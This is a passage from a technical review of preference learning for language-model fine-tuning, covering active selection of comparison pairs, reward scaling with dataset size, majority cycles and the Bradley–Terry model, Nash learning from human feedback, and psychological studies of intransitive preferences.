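| InfoMax | The most uncertain win probability | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | Two responses likely to be the best | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong response and its closest rival | +1.6 | +23.0 |
| DRTS | A likely best and a likely worst response | +12.7 | +31.2 |
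| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible difference | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| MaxMin | The best and worst after judging all 30 | +11.1 | +31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | A large and a small Qwen model's responses, without judging | +13.7 | +10.0 |

The older bandit methods did worse than random selection for fine-tuning, and two of them also did worse for reward modelling. These methods are designed to find the best response, so they tend to compare two good ones, which leaves little contrast to learn from.

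The new methods reduced the number of pairs needed for fine-tuning much more than for reward modelling. With 5,000 to 10,000 pairs, they produced better fine-tuned models than random selection did with 60,000. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that reward models depend more on variety, which random selection already provides.

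### Small, moderate or large margins?

The advice to choose large differences contradicts the earlier *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024), which recommends pairs with the smallest predicted margins. Yang, Cui and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt from the language model they were training and selected pairs for another round of DPO. They calculated margins from the model's implicit reward, which measures how much preference training has raised a response's probability. Pairs with the smallest margins gave better results than random pairs, and those with the largest margins gave worse results. Adding the 5,000 largest-margin pairs to the other 15,000 reduced performance.

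*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite choice. Its active method selected prompts with uncertain responses, then the pairs with the largest implicit margins. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the method did no better than random selection when a strong reward model was the judge, and worse when GPT-5-mini was. It also made each training cycle take about 20 times as long. Its one benefit was with a weaker model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs. With one judge, Gemma-2B's benchmark scores fell by an average of 9.6 points with random pairs and barely changed with selected ones.

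| Study | Pairs selected | Source of responses | Judge | What was trained | Compared with random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Smallest margins | The model in training | Reward model | Language model | Better |
| Shen and colleagues | Varied, moderate margins | Ten responses per prompt | Reward model | Reward model | Better |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Largest plausible margins | 30 language models | Language model | Both | Better |
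| Oh and colleagues | Largest margins | The model in training | Reward and language models | Language model | No consistent gain |
| Zhao and Jun | Small margins relative to uncertainty | Existing pairs | People | Reward model | Better |

The studies that recommend small, moderate and large margins all used automated judges, so using them can't explain the conflict. But the choice of judge may still favour small margins. A fixed reward model labels a close pair the same way every time, based on its own scoring, while a human vote on that pair might be close to random.

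The training method doesn't fully explain the disagreement either, because Yang et al. and Melikidze et al. both used DPO and reached opposite conclusions. But it does affect the size of the advantage. When Melikidze et al. replaced DPO with two related methods, IPO and SimPO, random selection did much better, though only with large datasets.

Which pairs work best depends on whether the goal is fine-tuning or training a reward model. DeltaQwen's pairs were the best for fine-tuning and the worst for reward modelling, while InfoMax's were worse than random for fine-tuning but at least as good as random for reward modelling. Yet DeltaUCB did well at both, so the goal doesn't explain why Shen and colleagues found moderate margins better for reward models. Their test may depend more on fine distinctions than a public benchmark does, because it required ranking 500 responses to the same prompt,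 many of them presumably similar.

A more likely explanation is that "margin" means different things in these studies. In Yang and colleagues' study, the response with the higher implicit reward won only 63% of the time among the largest-margin pairs, compared with 55% among the smallest. A large implicit margin was therefore a poor sign of a large difference in quality. Melikidze and colleagues predicted rewards with networks trained on the judge's own labels, and their 30 models differed widely in ability, so a large predicted margin more often reflected a real difference. This explanation would also fit the results of Oh and colleagues, who used implicit margins and found no gain. None of these studies changed only the type of margin, so the explanation is untested.

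Evidence from human labels is scarce and mixed. Zhao and Jun's rule beat random selection on recorded human choices. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several active methods on simulated control tasks. Active selection sometimes helped with artificial labels. With labels from crowdworkers, no active method beat the version of itself that chose pairs at random. All the reward models predicted those labels poorly, which suggests that disagreement between workers may have hidden any benefit. Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that random pairs sometimes beat pairs on which their predictors disagreed.

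### Comparisons across prompts

Raters normally compare two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model also allows comparisons between responses to different prompts. For example, a rater could judge whether a poem answers its prompt better than a piece of tax advice answers its own. Sun and colleagues supported such comparisons in 2024.

The statistical argument assumes that rewards follow normal distributions. Suppose responses to one prompt have rewards with variance s² around that prompt's average, and the averages have variance t² across prompts. The difference between two random responses then has variance

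- 2s² if they answer the same prompt
- 2s² + 2t² if they answer different prompts

Differences across prompts are therefore larger on average. If s and t are both 1, the average difference rises from 1.13 to 1.60. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two raters would then agree on 70% of pairs instead of 64%. The features of the two responses probably differ more too.

Shen and colleagues found that comparisons across prompts made all their selection methods more efficient in most cases. The method that selects the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes improved the most, but the D-optimal methods were still the best.

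One reason for caution is that some of the votes may teach the model which prompts get good answers, which doesn't help a developer who only ranks responses to the same prompt. In the example, half of the variance across prompts comes from the prompts' averages, which cancel out in such rankings.

The other concern is that reward models supplied all the labels. If such a model learned only from comparisons within prompts, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would leave its training loss unchanged. Its training data therefore don't determine which of two answers to different prompts is better, although the model will always choose consistently between them. People may find such comparisons strange or choose the answer whose topic they prefer, and these experiments can't show how much that would reduce the benefit.

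### How much reward do more comparisons buy?

Choosing better pairs has an effect similar to collecting more pairs, so its value depends on how quickly results improve with the number of comparisons. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that results improve very slowly.

Their theory treats responses as having independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation s. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses, of which a fraction q is relevant to a given prompt. Even a developer who knew all their rewards could do no better than choose the best one, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the average by about s√(2 ln N). Training is also limited by how far the language model may drift from the original, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence K. Together these give

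gain in reward ≤ s√( 2 min{K, ln(1 + 2qM)} )

A matching lower bound shows that the right choice of pairs can achieve growth of this order, even with noisy votes. The formula also suggests that the drift limit K should grow roughly with ln M, because a smaller limit wastes some of the data and a larger one risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

The team tested this with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to choose among up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. For the smallest model, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best reward achieved, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80% for √M and 57% for a straight line. The first two are too close to tell apart for this model, but √(ln M) fit the larger models better. The pattern also held when random noise changed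 a third of the labels.

Each increase in M added new prompts with 300 comparisons each, so the curve doesn't show what happens when a developer buys more comparisons for the same prompts or only one pair per prompt. The theory doesn't include the reward model's ability to generalise from the text, so the close fit doesn't prove that its explanation is correct.

If the curve holds for human votes, better selection mainly saves money. Going from 20,000 to 40,000 comparisons raises √(ln M) by only 3.4%, and a sixfold increase to 120,000 raises it by 8.7%. A schedule that makes each comparison worth two random ones could save $10,000 on a $20,000 collection, while spending the full $20,000 with that schedule would barely improve the result. Such small differences are hard to detect, which may be one reason experiments often find that random selection does as well. Aouad and colleagues didn't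 choose pairs adaptively, and it's unknown whether doing so would change the shape of the curve.

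## When can preferences be represented by a single ranking?

A reward model always ranks responses, but whether any ranking can match raters' preferences depends on how likely they are to prefer each response over another. The methods for ordering and selecting responses make different assumptions about these probabilities, from weak stochastic transitivity to the stronger Bradley–Terry model.

### From no cycle to Bradley–Terry

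Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons and B beats C in 60%. The conditions that hold then depend only on how often A beats C:

| A beats C | Strongest condition met | Next condition, which fails | What scores can reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | None | No majority cycle | Two of the three majorities |
| 50% | No majority cycle | Weak stochastic transitivity | Both majorities, but not the tie |
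| 55% | Weak stochastic transitivity | Strong stochastic transitivity | All three majorities |
| 65% | Strong stochastic transitivity | Bradley–Terry | The majorities and which preference is strongest |
| 69.2% | Bradley–Terry | – | All three win probabilities |

Weak stochastic transitivity differs from the absence of a cycle only when there are ties. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 60% of the time. Bradley–Terry requires 69.2%, because the odds of A over C must be the product of the other two odds, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

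If 55% of raters prefer A to C, a ranking agrees with every majority, but the score differences don't reflect how strong the preferences are. Any scores that put A above B and B above C make the difference between A and C the largest, although raters are most divided on that pair. If 65% prefer A to C, the pair with the largest score difference is also the one with the strongest preference. The logistic function still doesn't fit, but a curve that rises more slowly would. Random clicks by some raters flatten the curve in this way.

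### A cycle from consistent raters

A majority cycle doesn't require anyone to be confused. Three raters with perfectly consistent preferences can produce one:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox, so no single ranking can match all three.

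If each rater stands for a group of people, the cycle persists even when the groups are unequal, as long as each is less than half the population. With groups of 40%, 30% and 30%, for example, 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A.

Real populations would also include people with the other three possible rankings, who weaken the cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) simulated random divisions of a population among all six rankings and found a cycle in about 6% of them. The simulation treated every division as equally likely, but a cycle is much less likely if most people agree that C contains a serious error.

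### When scores can reproduce every majority

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair of responses is tied, scores can reproduce every majority preference if and only if there is no majority cycle. They require only that the response preferred by the majority have the higher score, so the result covers any reward model that gives each response one score, whether or not it uses the logistic function.

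One direction is immediate, since no ranking agrees with every majority in a cycle.

For the other direction, suppose there is no cycle. Then some response must beat all the others. Otherwise, we could start at any response, move to one that beats it, and keep going this way. With finitely many responses, this path would eventually return to a response it had already visited, completing a cycle. The unbeaten response gets the highest score. Removing it leaves a smaller set without a cycle, whose unbeaten response gets the second-highest score. Repeating this gives every response a score.

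Cycles can be found by checking only groups of three responses, because any set that contains a cycle also contains one of length three. In a cycle of four, for example, A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one. Ten responses contain 120 triples to check.

The theorem guarantees that suitable scores exist, but Bradley–Terry training may not find them. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other three rank them C, A, B. C beats both A and B three votes to two, so the majority order is C, A, B. But when each pair appears equally often, a fitted Bradley–Terry model orders responses by Borda score, and A has the highest because all five raters prefer it to B. This isn't obviously a mistake, since A is everyone's first or second choice, while two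 of the five raters rank C last.

### Why small panels produce cycles

Liu and colleagues' second result seems to rule out reward models almost entirely. They prove that, for a fixed panel of at least three raters who each rank all the responses, the probability of a cycle in the panel's majority preferences approaches one as the number of responses grows.

They first assume that each rater draws a ranking completely at random. Three raters can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, of which 12 form a cycle, so the probability is 1/18, or 5.6%. Now divide n responses into separate groups of three. The groups are independent, which gives

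P(no cycle) ≤ (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋

where ⌊n/3⌋ is n/3 rounded down. The probability of a cycle is then at least 16% for nine responses, 44% for 30 and 85% for 100. The true values are higher, because this argument ignores all the triples that cut across groups.

Random rankings don't describe people comparing good and bad answers well, so the second version of the theorem uses the Luce model, in which some responses can be better than others. Each response has a weight. A rater picks a first choice with probability proportional to weight, then picks a second from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on until all are ranked. If all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits, the probability of a cycle still approaches one.

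But in the Luce model, the probability that a rater places response i above response j is

λᵢ / (λᵢ + λⱼ)

where λᵢ and λⱼ are the two weights. This is exactly the Bradley–Terry model, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. The population therefore meets the strictest condition in the first table, and a single ranking represents its majorities perfectly. The cycles come from the small panel, whose majority sometimes differs from the population's.

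Whether more raters would remove a cycle depends on the population. For three responses, the probabilities are as follows:

| Population | Cycle with three raters | Cycle with a very large panel |
|---|---|---|
| Luce model with win probabilities of 60%, 60% and 69% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Every ranking equally likely | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| Equal thirds with the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B | 22% | 100% |

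In the first population, cycles become less likely as the panel grows, and with 269 raters their probability is below 0.1%. In the second, every pair is exactly tied, so chance determines the panel's majorities however large the panel is. Only the third population itself has a majority cycle, and a larger panel is more likely to show it.

Liu and colleagues' bound for the Luce model weakens in the same way as raters are added. Suppose the largest weight is twice the smallest, so that the best response beats the worst 67% of the time. With three raters, the bound guarantees a 50% chance of a cycle once there are about 29,000 responses. With five, it takes about 17 million. Cycles actually appear with far fewer responses, but it is clear that the number needed rises with the number of raters.

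More responses give a panel more chances to err. If a response beats each of its rivals with probability 0.9, a majority of three raters prefers any given rival 2.8% of the time, so among 100 rivals about three will beat it by chance. Adding responses also brings their weights closer together, because the weights lie between fixed limits. With 100 responses spread over a score range of 3, neighbours differ by about 0.03 on average, so the better of two neighbours wins with probability of about 0.508. Most cycles will involve such near-ties, where the wrong order does little harm.

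### What the theorem implies for a real dataset

Preference datasets usually have two responses per prompt, which can't form a cycle. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, but one person's ranking can't contain a cycle either. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that labellers typically rank only a few responses. Their theorem would apply more directly to a project in which three to five people each ranked dozens of answers to the same prompt. Even then, the reward model would normally train on individual votes and pool evidence from similar responses.

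The result is a good reason not to treat majorities from small panels as settled. A developer who finds a cycle among three pairs, each decided by two votes to one, has learned almost nothing about the population. The cycle can be shown to be real only if all three majorities are reliable, which takes roughly 67 raters per pair if each majority is about 60% and the error tolerance is 5%. The theorem doesn't establish whether human populations have such cycles, which is an empirical question.

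### Finer features and disagreement

The analysis so far treats responses as separate items, but a reward model scores them through features, so two responses with the same features must get the same score. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) study how the choice of features affects the problem. They assume each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own scores. The average of several such models usually isn't a Bradley–Terry model, and it can contain cycles.

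Let p be the true win probability for a pair and p̃ its average over all the pairs that the features can't tell apart. The training loss above the lowest possible value then splits exactly into two parts:

excess loss = average KL(p, p̃) + average KL(p̃, σ(d))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how badly the second probability predicts votes drawn from the first, and d is the difference between the two scores. Dong and colleagues call the first part the embedding loss, which is the information lost because the features are too coarse. The second part, the agreement cost, is the error that remains because one score per response can't reproduce all the averaged probabilities.

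Their example is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. To make it concrete, suppose A is a poem that rhymes, B is a funny one, and C does both. If the model's only feature is rhyme, it can't distinguish A from C. Against B, one of them wins two thirds of the time and the other one third, so the model sees an even split. If the model has both features, it can distinguish all three poems, but the best it can do with a symmetrical cycle is to give them equal scores. The losses per pair of different poems are:

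| Features | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhyme only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Rhyme and humour | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

The extra feature turns one kind of error into the other without changing the total. In general, adding a feature can't raise a model's lowest achievable total, because the model can always leave the feature unused. Dong and colleagues prove that as features become finer, a lower bound on the embedding loss falls and a lower bound on the agreement cost rises. This result is weaker than a trade-off in the total loss.

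They also measured the embedding loss and the agreement cost on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and human judgements of chatbot conversations. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. In the synthetic experiment, each larger set of features contained the smaller ones, so a rise in the total must come from how the team fitted or estimated the scores. Finite training data can also make a richer model worse through ordinary overfitting, which does not require cycles in the preferences.

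The agreement cost counts every departure from the Bradley–Terry model, so it doesn't measure cycles alone. Dong and colleagues add up the log-odds around each triple (A over B, B over C, and C over A). Under Bradley–Terry the sum is zero. It is 2.08 for the 2/3 cycle, but it is also 0.61 for the harmless case in which A beats C 55% of the time, even though a ranking agrees with every majority there. The decomposition does establish that neither a larger network nor more comparisons can remove this part of the error while each response has a single score.

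### How much does a cycle cost?

A ranking can be wrong on one pair and still be useful. In the cycle where A beats B and B beats C with 60% of votes each, and C beats A with 55%, the best ranking (the Kemeny order) matches 55% of votes on average. Following the majority on each pair separately would match 58.3%. The cycle therefore lowers agreement by 3.3 percentage points, which is small compared with the 41.7% of votes that even following every majority would fail to match.

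For a cycle of three, the best ranking reverses the pair with the closest majority. The loss summed over the three pairs is twice the amount by which that majority exceeds one half, so it is small when the pair is nearly tied. When all three majorities are two thirds, the loss averages about 11 percentage points per pair, and a developer has more reason to worry.

Cycles can also leave much of the order intact. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, any set of responses divides in exactly one way into ordered groups, where every member of a higher group beats every member of a lower one. Each group is either a single response or a set connected by a cycle. If ten responses contain one cycle of three and no other, a ranking can agree with the majority on 44 of the 45 pairs. A developer who only wants the best response can ignore any cycle below it.

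Borda scores provide an order even when the top options form a cycle, but the ranking that training produces depends on which pairs the developer has raters compare. If raters in the 2/3 cycle compare only A with B and B with C, the fitted scores put A first and predict that A beats C 80% of the time, although raters prefer C 67% of the time. If they had compared only B with C and C with A, B would have come first. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, the choice of pairs affects only how precisely the developer learns the scores, but when it doesn't, an adaptive schedule can also change the ranking.

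According to Dong and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues showed in 2025 that standard training respects majorities if a single rater labels each pair. For example, when every pair has one vote and the votes contain no cycle, the top response wins all its comparisons, the second wins all but one, and so on, so counting wins recovers the order. But on a close pair, a single vote often differs from what most people would choose.

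### Nash learning from human feedback

An alternative is to drop the single ranking. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) trains a preference model that reads two responses together and predicts the probability that a person prefers the first. Because the model doesn't derive this probability from separate scores, it can represent any cycle. The paper then treats the choice of responses as a game in which two players each choose a policy, meaning a set of probabilities for giving each possible response, and try to produce the response that people prefer. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the cycle with majorities of 60%, 60% and 55%, the equilibrium policy gives A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. Each of the three responses wins exactly half its comparisons against this mixture, while a model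 that always gave A would lose to C 55% of the time.

The equilibrium mixture also changes smoothly as the population changes. Munos and colleagues describe three nearly equal types of people whose combined preferences form a cycle. A policy that maximises the Bradley–Terry reward always gives the first response when one type makes up 32.3% of the population, but always gives the second when that type makes up 34.3%. In both cases, the equilibrium gives each response close to one third of the time.

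If one response beats all the others, the equilibrium gives only that response, even if its majorities are 51%. In a Bradley–Terry population, a reward model would select the same response. Liu and colleagues prove that a panel of fixed size is increasingly unlikely to have such a winner as the number of responses grows, and they present the resulting mixtures as a way to preserve minority preferences. Under the Luce model, though, the population has a single best response if the weights differ, so the mixture reflects the panel's sampling error. Even when a cycle is real, the equilibrium may not include every response. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, four responses form a cycle and the equilibrium never gives the fourth.

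Munos and colleagues find the equilibrium with Nash-MD, an algorithm that repeatedly improves the language model against a blend of its current and original versions. A penalty keeps the model close to the original, as in standard RLHF. They prove that the distance to the penalised equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T steps. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that simply training a model against itself may be unstable, and adds a stabilising step.

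The experimental evidence is limited. On a summarisation task judged by another language model, PaLM 2, the best version of Nash-MD beat a standard RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues don't present this as proof of superiority, because the two methods used different learned models and the team hadn't tuned them thoroughly.

The 1/T rate counts training steps, not human comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the analysis assumes a known preference model. Learning the win probabilities is where the method can become expensive. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021) gives the number of comparisons needed to get within ε of the equilibrium's guarantee among n responses, ignoring constants and logarithms:

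- n²/ε² in the worst case
- n/ε² in easier cases, such as a symmetrical game of rock, paper, scissors extended to n options

Under strong stochastic transitivity, n/ε² comparisons are always enough to find a response that no other beats by more than ε. With 100 responses and ε = 0.05, that is 40,000 comparisons, versus 4 million in the worst case without transitivity. The worst case has an extra factor of n because knowing that A beats B and B beats C then implies nothing about A and C, so raters may have to compare every pair directly.

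A neural preference model can avoid many of these comparisons by learning from similar pairs, just as a reward model does. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) analyses learning when the true preference model belongs to a known finite set, so the comparisons needed depend on the complexity of that set instead of the number of responses. A preference model also takes more computation to use. A reward model needs eight evaluations to score eight candidate responses, while a preference model needs 28 to compare every pair.

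## Do human preferences form cycles in practice?

When a preference dataset has only a few ratings per pair, sampling error alone produces many cycles, so counting cycles doesn't on its own show whether human preferences are cyclic.

### False cycles from small samples

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.55, B beats C with probability 0.55, and A beats C with probability 0.60. The true order is A, B, C, and the probabilities are almost exactly what a Bradley–Terry model would produce. Three separate raters judge each pair, nine people in all. The majority of three favours A over B with probability 0.575, B over C with probability 0.575, and A over C with probability 0.648. A false cycle can arise in two ways:

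- A beats B, B beats C and C beats A: 0.575 × 0.575 × 0.352 = 0.116
- B beats A, C beats B and A beats C: 0.425 × 0.425 × 0.648 = 0.117

About 23% of such triples therefore show a majority cycle. Coin tosses would give 25%, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

| Raters per pair | Triples with a false cycle | Cost per triple at $0.50 per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | $1.50 |
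| 3 | 23% | $4.50 |
| 9 | 21% | $13.50 |
| 25 | 15% | $37.50 |
| 67 | 7% | $100.50 |
| 269 | 0.3% | $403.50 |

Real cycles are hard to recognise in such data. If three responses formed a real cycle, each beating the next with probability 0.55, three raters per pair would show a cycle in 27% of such triples, barely more than the 23% that would show one if no real cycle existed. The rate of false cycles would fall to about 5% if the same three people judged all three pairs and each followed a consistent ranking.

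The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how far preferences are from a ranking. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of 102 items in perfect order except for one reversed pair. The reversal creates one cycle if the two items are two places apart, and 100 if they are the first and last.

### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence that a single person can have cyclical preferences comes from Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. The psychologist Amos Tversky designed five gambles to provoke them:

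| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and take the larger prize, choosing A over B, B over C, and so on. The difference in chances between A and E is easier to see, so he expected the same people to choose E over A for its better odds.

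In a preliminary session, 8 of 18 Harvard students chose roughly this way. These eight came back for five weekly sessions and judged every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier choices harder to remember. The first participant chose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 85%, C over D 80% and D over E 85%, but chose E over A 85% of the time. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, and for five of them the violation was statistically significant under Tversky's test.

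In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students and adjusted the applicants to each student's earlier choices. With three choices per pair, 30.7% of triples were cyclical. Even a model that assumed weak stochastic transitivity predicted 19.9%, because so few repetitions produce many false cycles.

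Tversky wanted to know whether cycles could be produced reliably, not how common they are. Several earlier preference experiments had found no significant violations of transitivity. The effect also depended on the gambles. In a separate group of 36 students, 13 met the screening criterion with the original gambles, but only six did when the chances of winning were further apart.

### A fixed order with errors, or a mixture of orders

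People often choose differently when they see the same pair again. One explanation is that each person has a fixed ranking and makes occasional errors, but still picks the preferred option at least half the time. If so, the person's majority choices must satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, the condition Tversky tested.

Alternatively, a person's ranking may change from moment to moment. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a professor who always meets a student at whichever of three places is closest. The professor teaches in a different building on each of three days, so the ranking by distance is A > B > C on Monday, B > C > A on Wednesday and C > A > B on Friday, as in Condorcet's paradox. Over many weeks, the professor's choices favor A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. These majorities form a cycle, although every choice follows that day's ranking.

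The mixture hypothesis can still be wrong. Any ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so for any mixture of rankings

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

This is called a triangle inequality. For up to five options, a mixture of rankings can explain the choice probabilities if and only if they satisfy all such inequalities. Neither hypothesis implies the other:

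| A over B | B over C | C over A | Sum | Fixed order with errors | Mixture of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 1.9 | Possible | Possible |
| 67% | 67% | 67% | 2.0 | Ruled out | Possible |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 2.1 | Possible | Ruled out |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 2.4 | Ruled out | Ruled out |

### What the re-analysis found

Observed shares can violate an inequality by chance, so both hypotheses need a statistical test. The usual test is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the data fit with and without the inequalities. Tversky used the standard chi-square distribution for this test, which is generally wrong for hypotheses made of inequalities. Regenwetter and colleagues report that Iverson and Falmagne corrected this in 1985 and found that only one of Tversky's violations of weak stochastic transitivity was significant.

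Regenwetter and colleagues then tested the mixture hypothesis on the same data. Six of the eight participants broke at least one triangle inequality, but only one did so significantly (p = 0.01), and another was borderline (p = 0.05). The first participant chose A over C 70% of the time, C over E 60%, and E over A 85%. These shares add up to 2.15, above the limit of 2, but with 20 choices per pair, the sum has a standard error of about 0.17.

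They also repeated the experiment with 18 students, whom they didn't screen for cyclical choices. Each student made 20 choices for every pair in three sets of gambles: an updated version of Tversky's, one in which all the gambles had the same average winnings, and one with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Only 2 of the 54 resulting datasets violated the mixture hypothesis significantly, and both came from the same student. If the hypothesis held for every student, testing 54 datasets at the 5% level would still produce up to about three significant violations on average.

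The replication also shows that counting cycles is misleading. Each dataset contained 200 triples of choices, and random choosing would make about 50 of them cyclical. The two datasets with significant violations had 29 and 46 cycles, but 12 datasets without a significant violation had more than 29.

These results are good evidence against strong cycles in individual preferences, but weaker evidence against mild ones. A cycle with three equal majorities breaks a triangle inequality only when those majorities exceed two thirds. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated that their test would detect 77% of violations on average, but they drew these violations evenly from all the probabilities that the hypothesis excludes. The test would have less power against violations close to the boundary.

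Choice shares also can't show whether any single set of answers was consistent. Suppose someone prefers A over B, B over C and C over A on two thirds of occasions, and gives the three opposite answers on the rest. This person never follows a ranking but has the same choice shares as the professor. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts two assumptions. Under the first, people draw a new ranking for every choice. Under the second, their preferences stay fixed within a block of questions, and errors explain the remaining variation. Testing the second requires complete sets of answers, and asking each question twice within a block helps to estimate the error rate.

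### The dispute over individual preferences

Researchers still disagree about Tversky's result. *Risky decision making* lists several later studies that failed to reproduce the pattern, including *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007). But *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2020) re-examined replications of the gambling task and found many people whose choices violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. Its model assumes that people compare gambles one feature at a time, weighing the difference in prizes against the difference in chances of winning.

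Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Ranyard and colleagues call preferences intransitive if the majority choices form a cycle, while Regenwetter and colleagues call them intransitive only if no mixture of rankings could explain the choices. The professor's preferences would be intransitive under the first definition but not the second. The first definition matters more for a reward model that gives each response one score, because no set of scores can match the professor's majority choices, even if each choice was sensible.

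Other gambles also provide some evidence of cycles. *Dominance and transitivity* describes an experiment with gambles that each had three possible outcomes. X had a better outcome than Y in two of the three cases, Y had a better outcome than Z in two, and Z had a better outcome than X in two. Choosing whichever gamble usually gives the better outcome would therefore lead to a cycle. A re-analysis that allowed for errors found small but significant violations of transitivity in 4 of 11 such triples. However, more of the observed cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one this rule predicts, so the rule doesn't explain them.

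### Cycles in groups

Reward models usually learn from many people, and because of Condorcet's paradox, individual consistency says little about whether groups have cycles.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the mixture test to 107 datasets that pooled choices from different people and found only four significant violations. This supports the idea that individuals choose according to rankings, but it doesn't show that majority cycles are rare. If every person has a ranking, the group is by definition a mixture of rankings and passes the test, even if its majorities form a cycle.

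Majority cycles seem to occur in practice. In 2001, the political scientist Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard reported one in a poll of Danish voters about who should be prime minister. This example shows that a large electorate can have a cycle, but not how often this happens. In a poll of 1,000 people, each share has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a cycle with majorities of 51% could easily be the result of sampling error.

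A majority cycle is impossible if more than half of the people have the same ranking, since they win every vote. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) provides some relevant evidence from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. The paper fits a mixture of Bradley–Terry models to human choices and finds three main patterns. The largest, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, protects people of high status such as doctors and executives, and the third has 15%.

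If 59%, 26% and 15% of people held these as fixed rankings, there could be no majority cycle. But the weights are shares of comparisons, not of people, and choices within each pattern are noisy. For pairs where the largest pattern is almost evenly split, the smaller patterns can decide the majority, so cycles among those pairs remain possible.

### Ratings of model responses

Papers on language models sometimes treat cycles as an established fact. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that human preferences "exhibit cycles" because different attributes dominate different comparisons. This is plausible, since raters might overlook one extra factual error in a better-written answer but not three, just as Tversky's participants overlooked small differences in odds. Only data can show whether this happens often enough to matter.

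A direct test needs at least three responses to the same prompt, with many ratings of every pair. There seems to be no such test in the published literature. Most of the datasets described earlier have too few raters per pair. Even with the 25 ratings per pair that Jiang and colleagues collected, 15% of triples like the one above would show a false cycle. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found cycles among language models, but those cycles come from combining votes on many prompts, so they don't show a cycle among particular responses.

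*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large dataset of human preferences between long answers, reports cycle rates of 4.7% to 15.3% for language models acting as judges, so these rates are not evidence about cycles in human preferences.

### What a convincing test would need

A test for cycles could begin with 100 randomly chosen prompts and three responses to each. In the first stage, 25 separate raters judge each pair, which takes 7,500 comparisons. If every triple resembled the example at the start of this section, about 15 of the 100 would show a false cycle.

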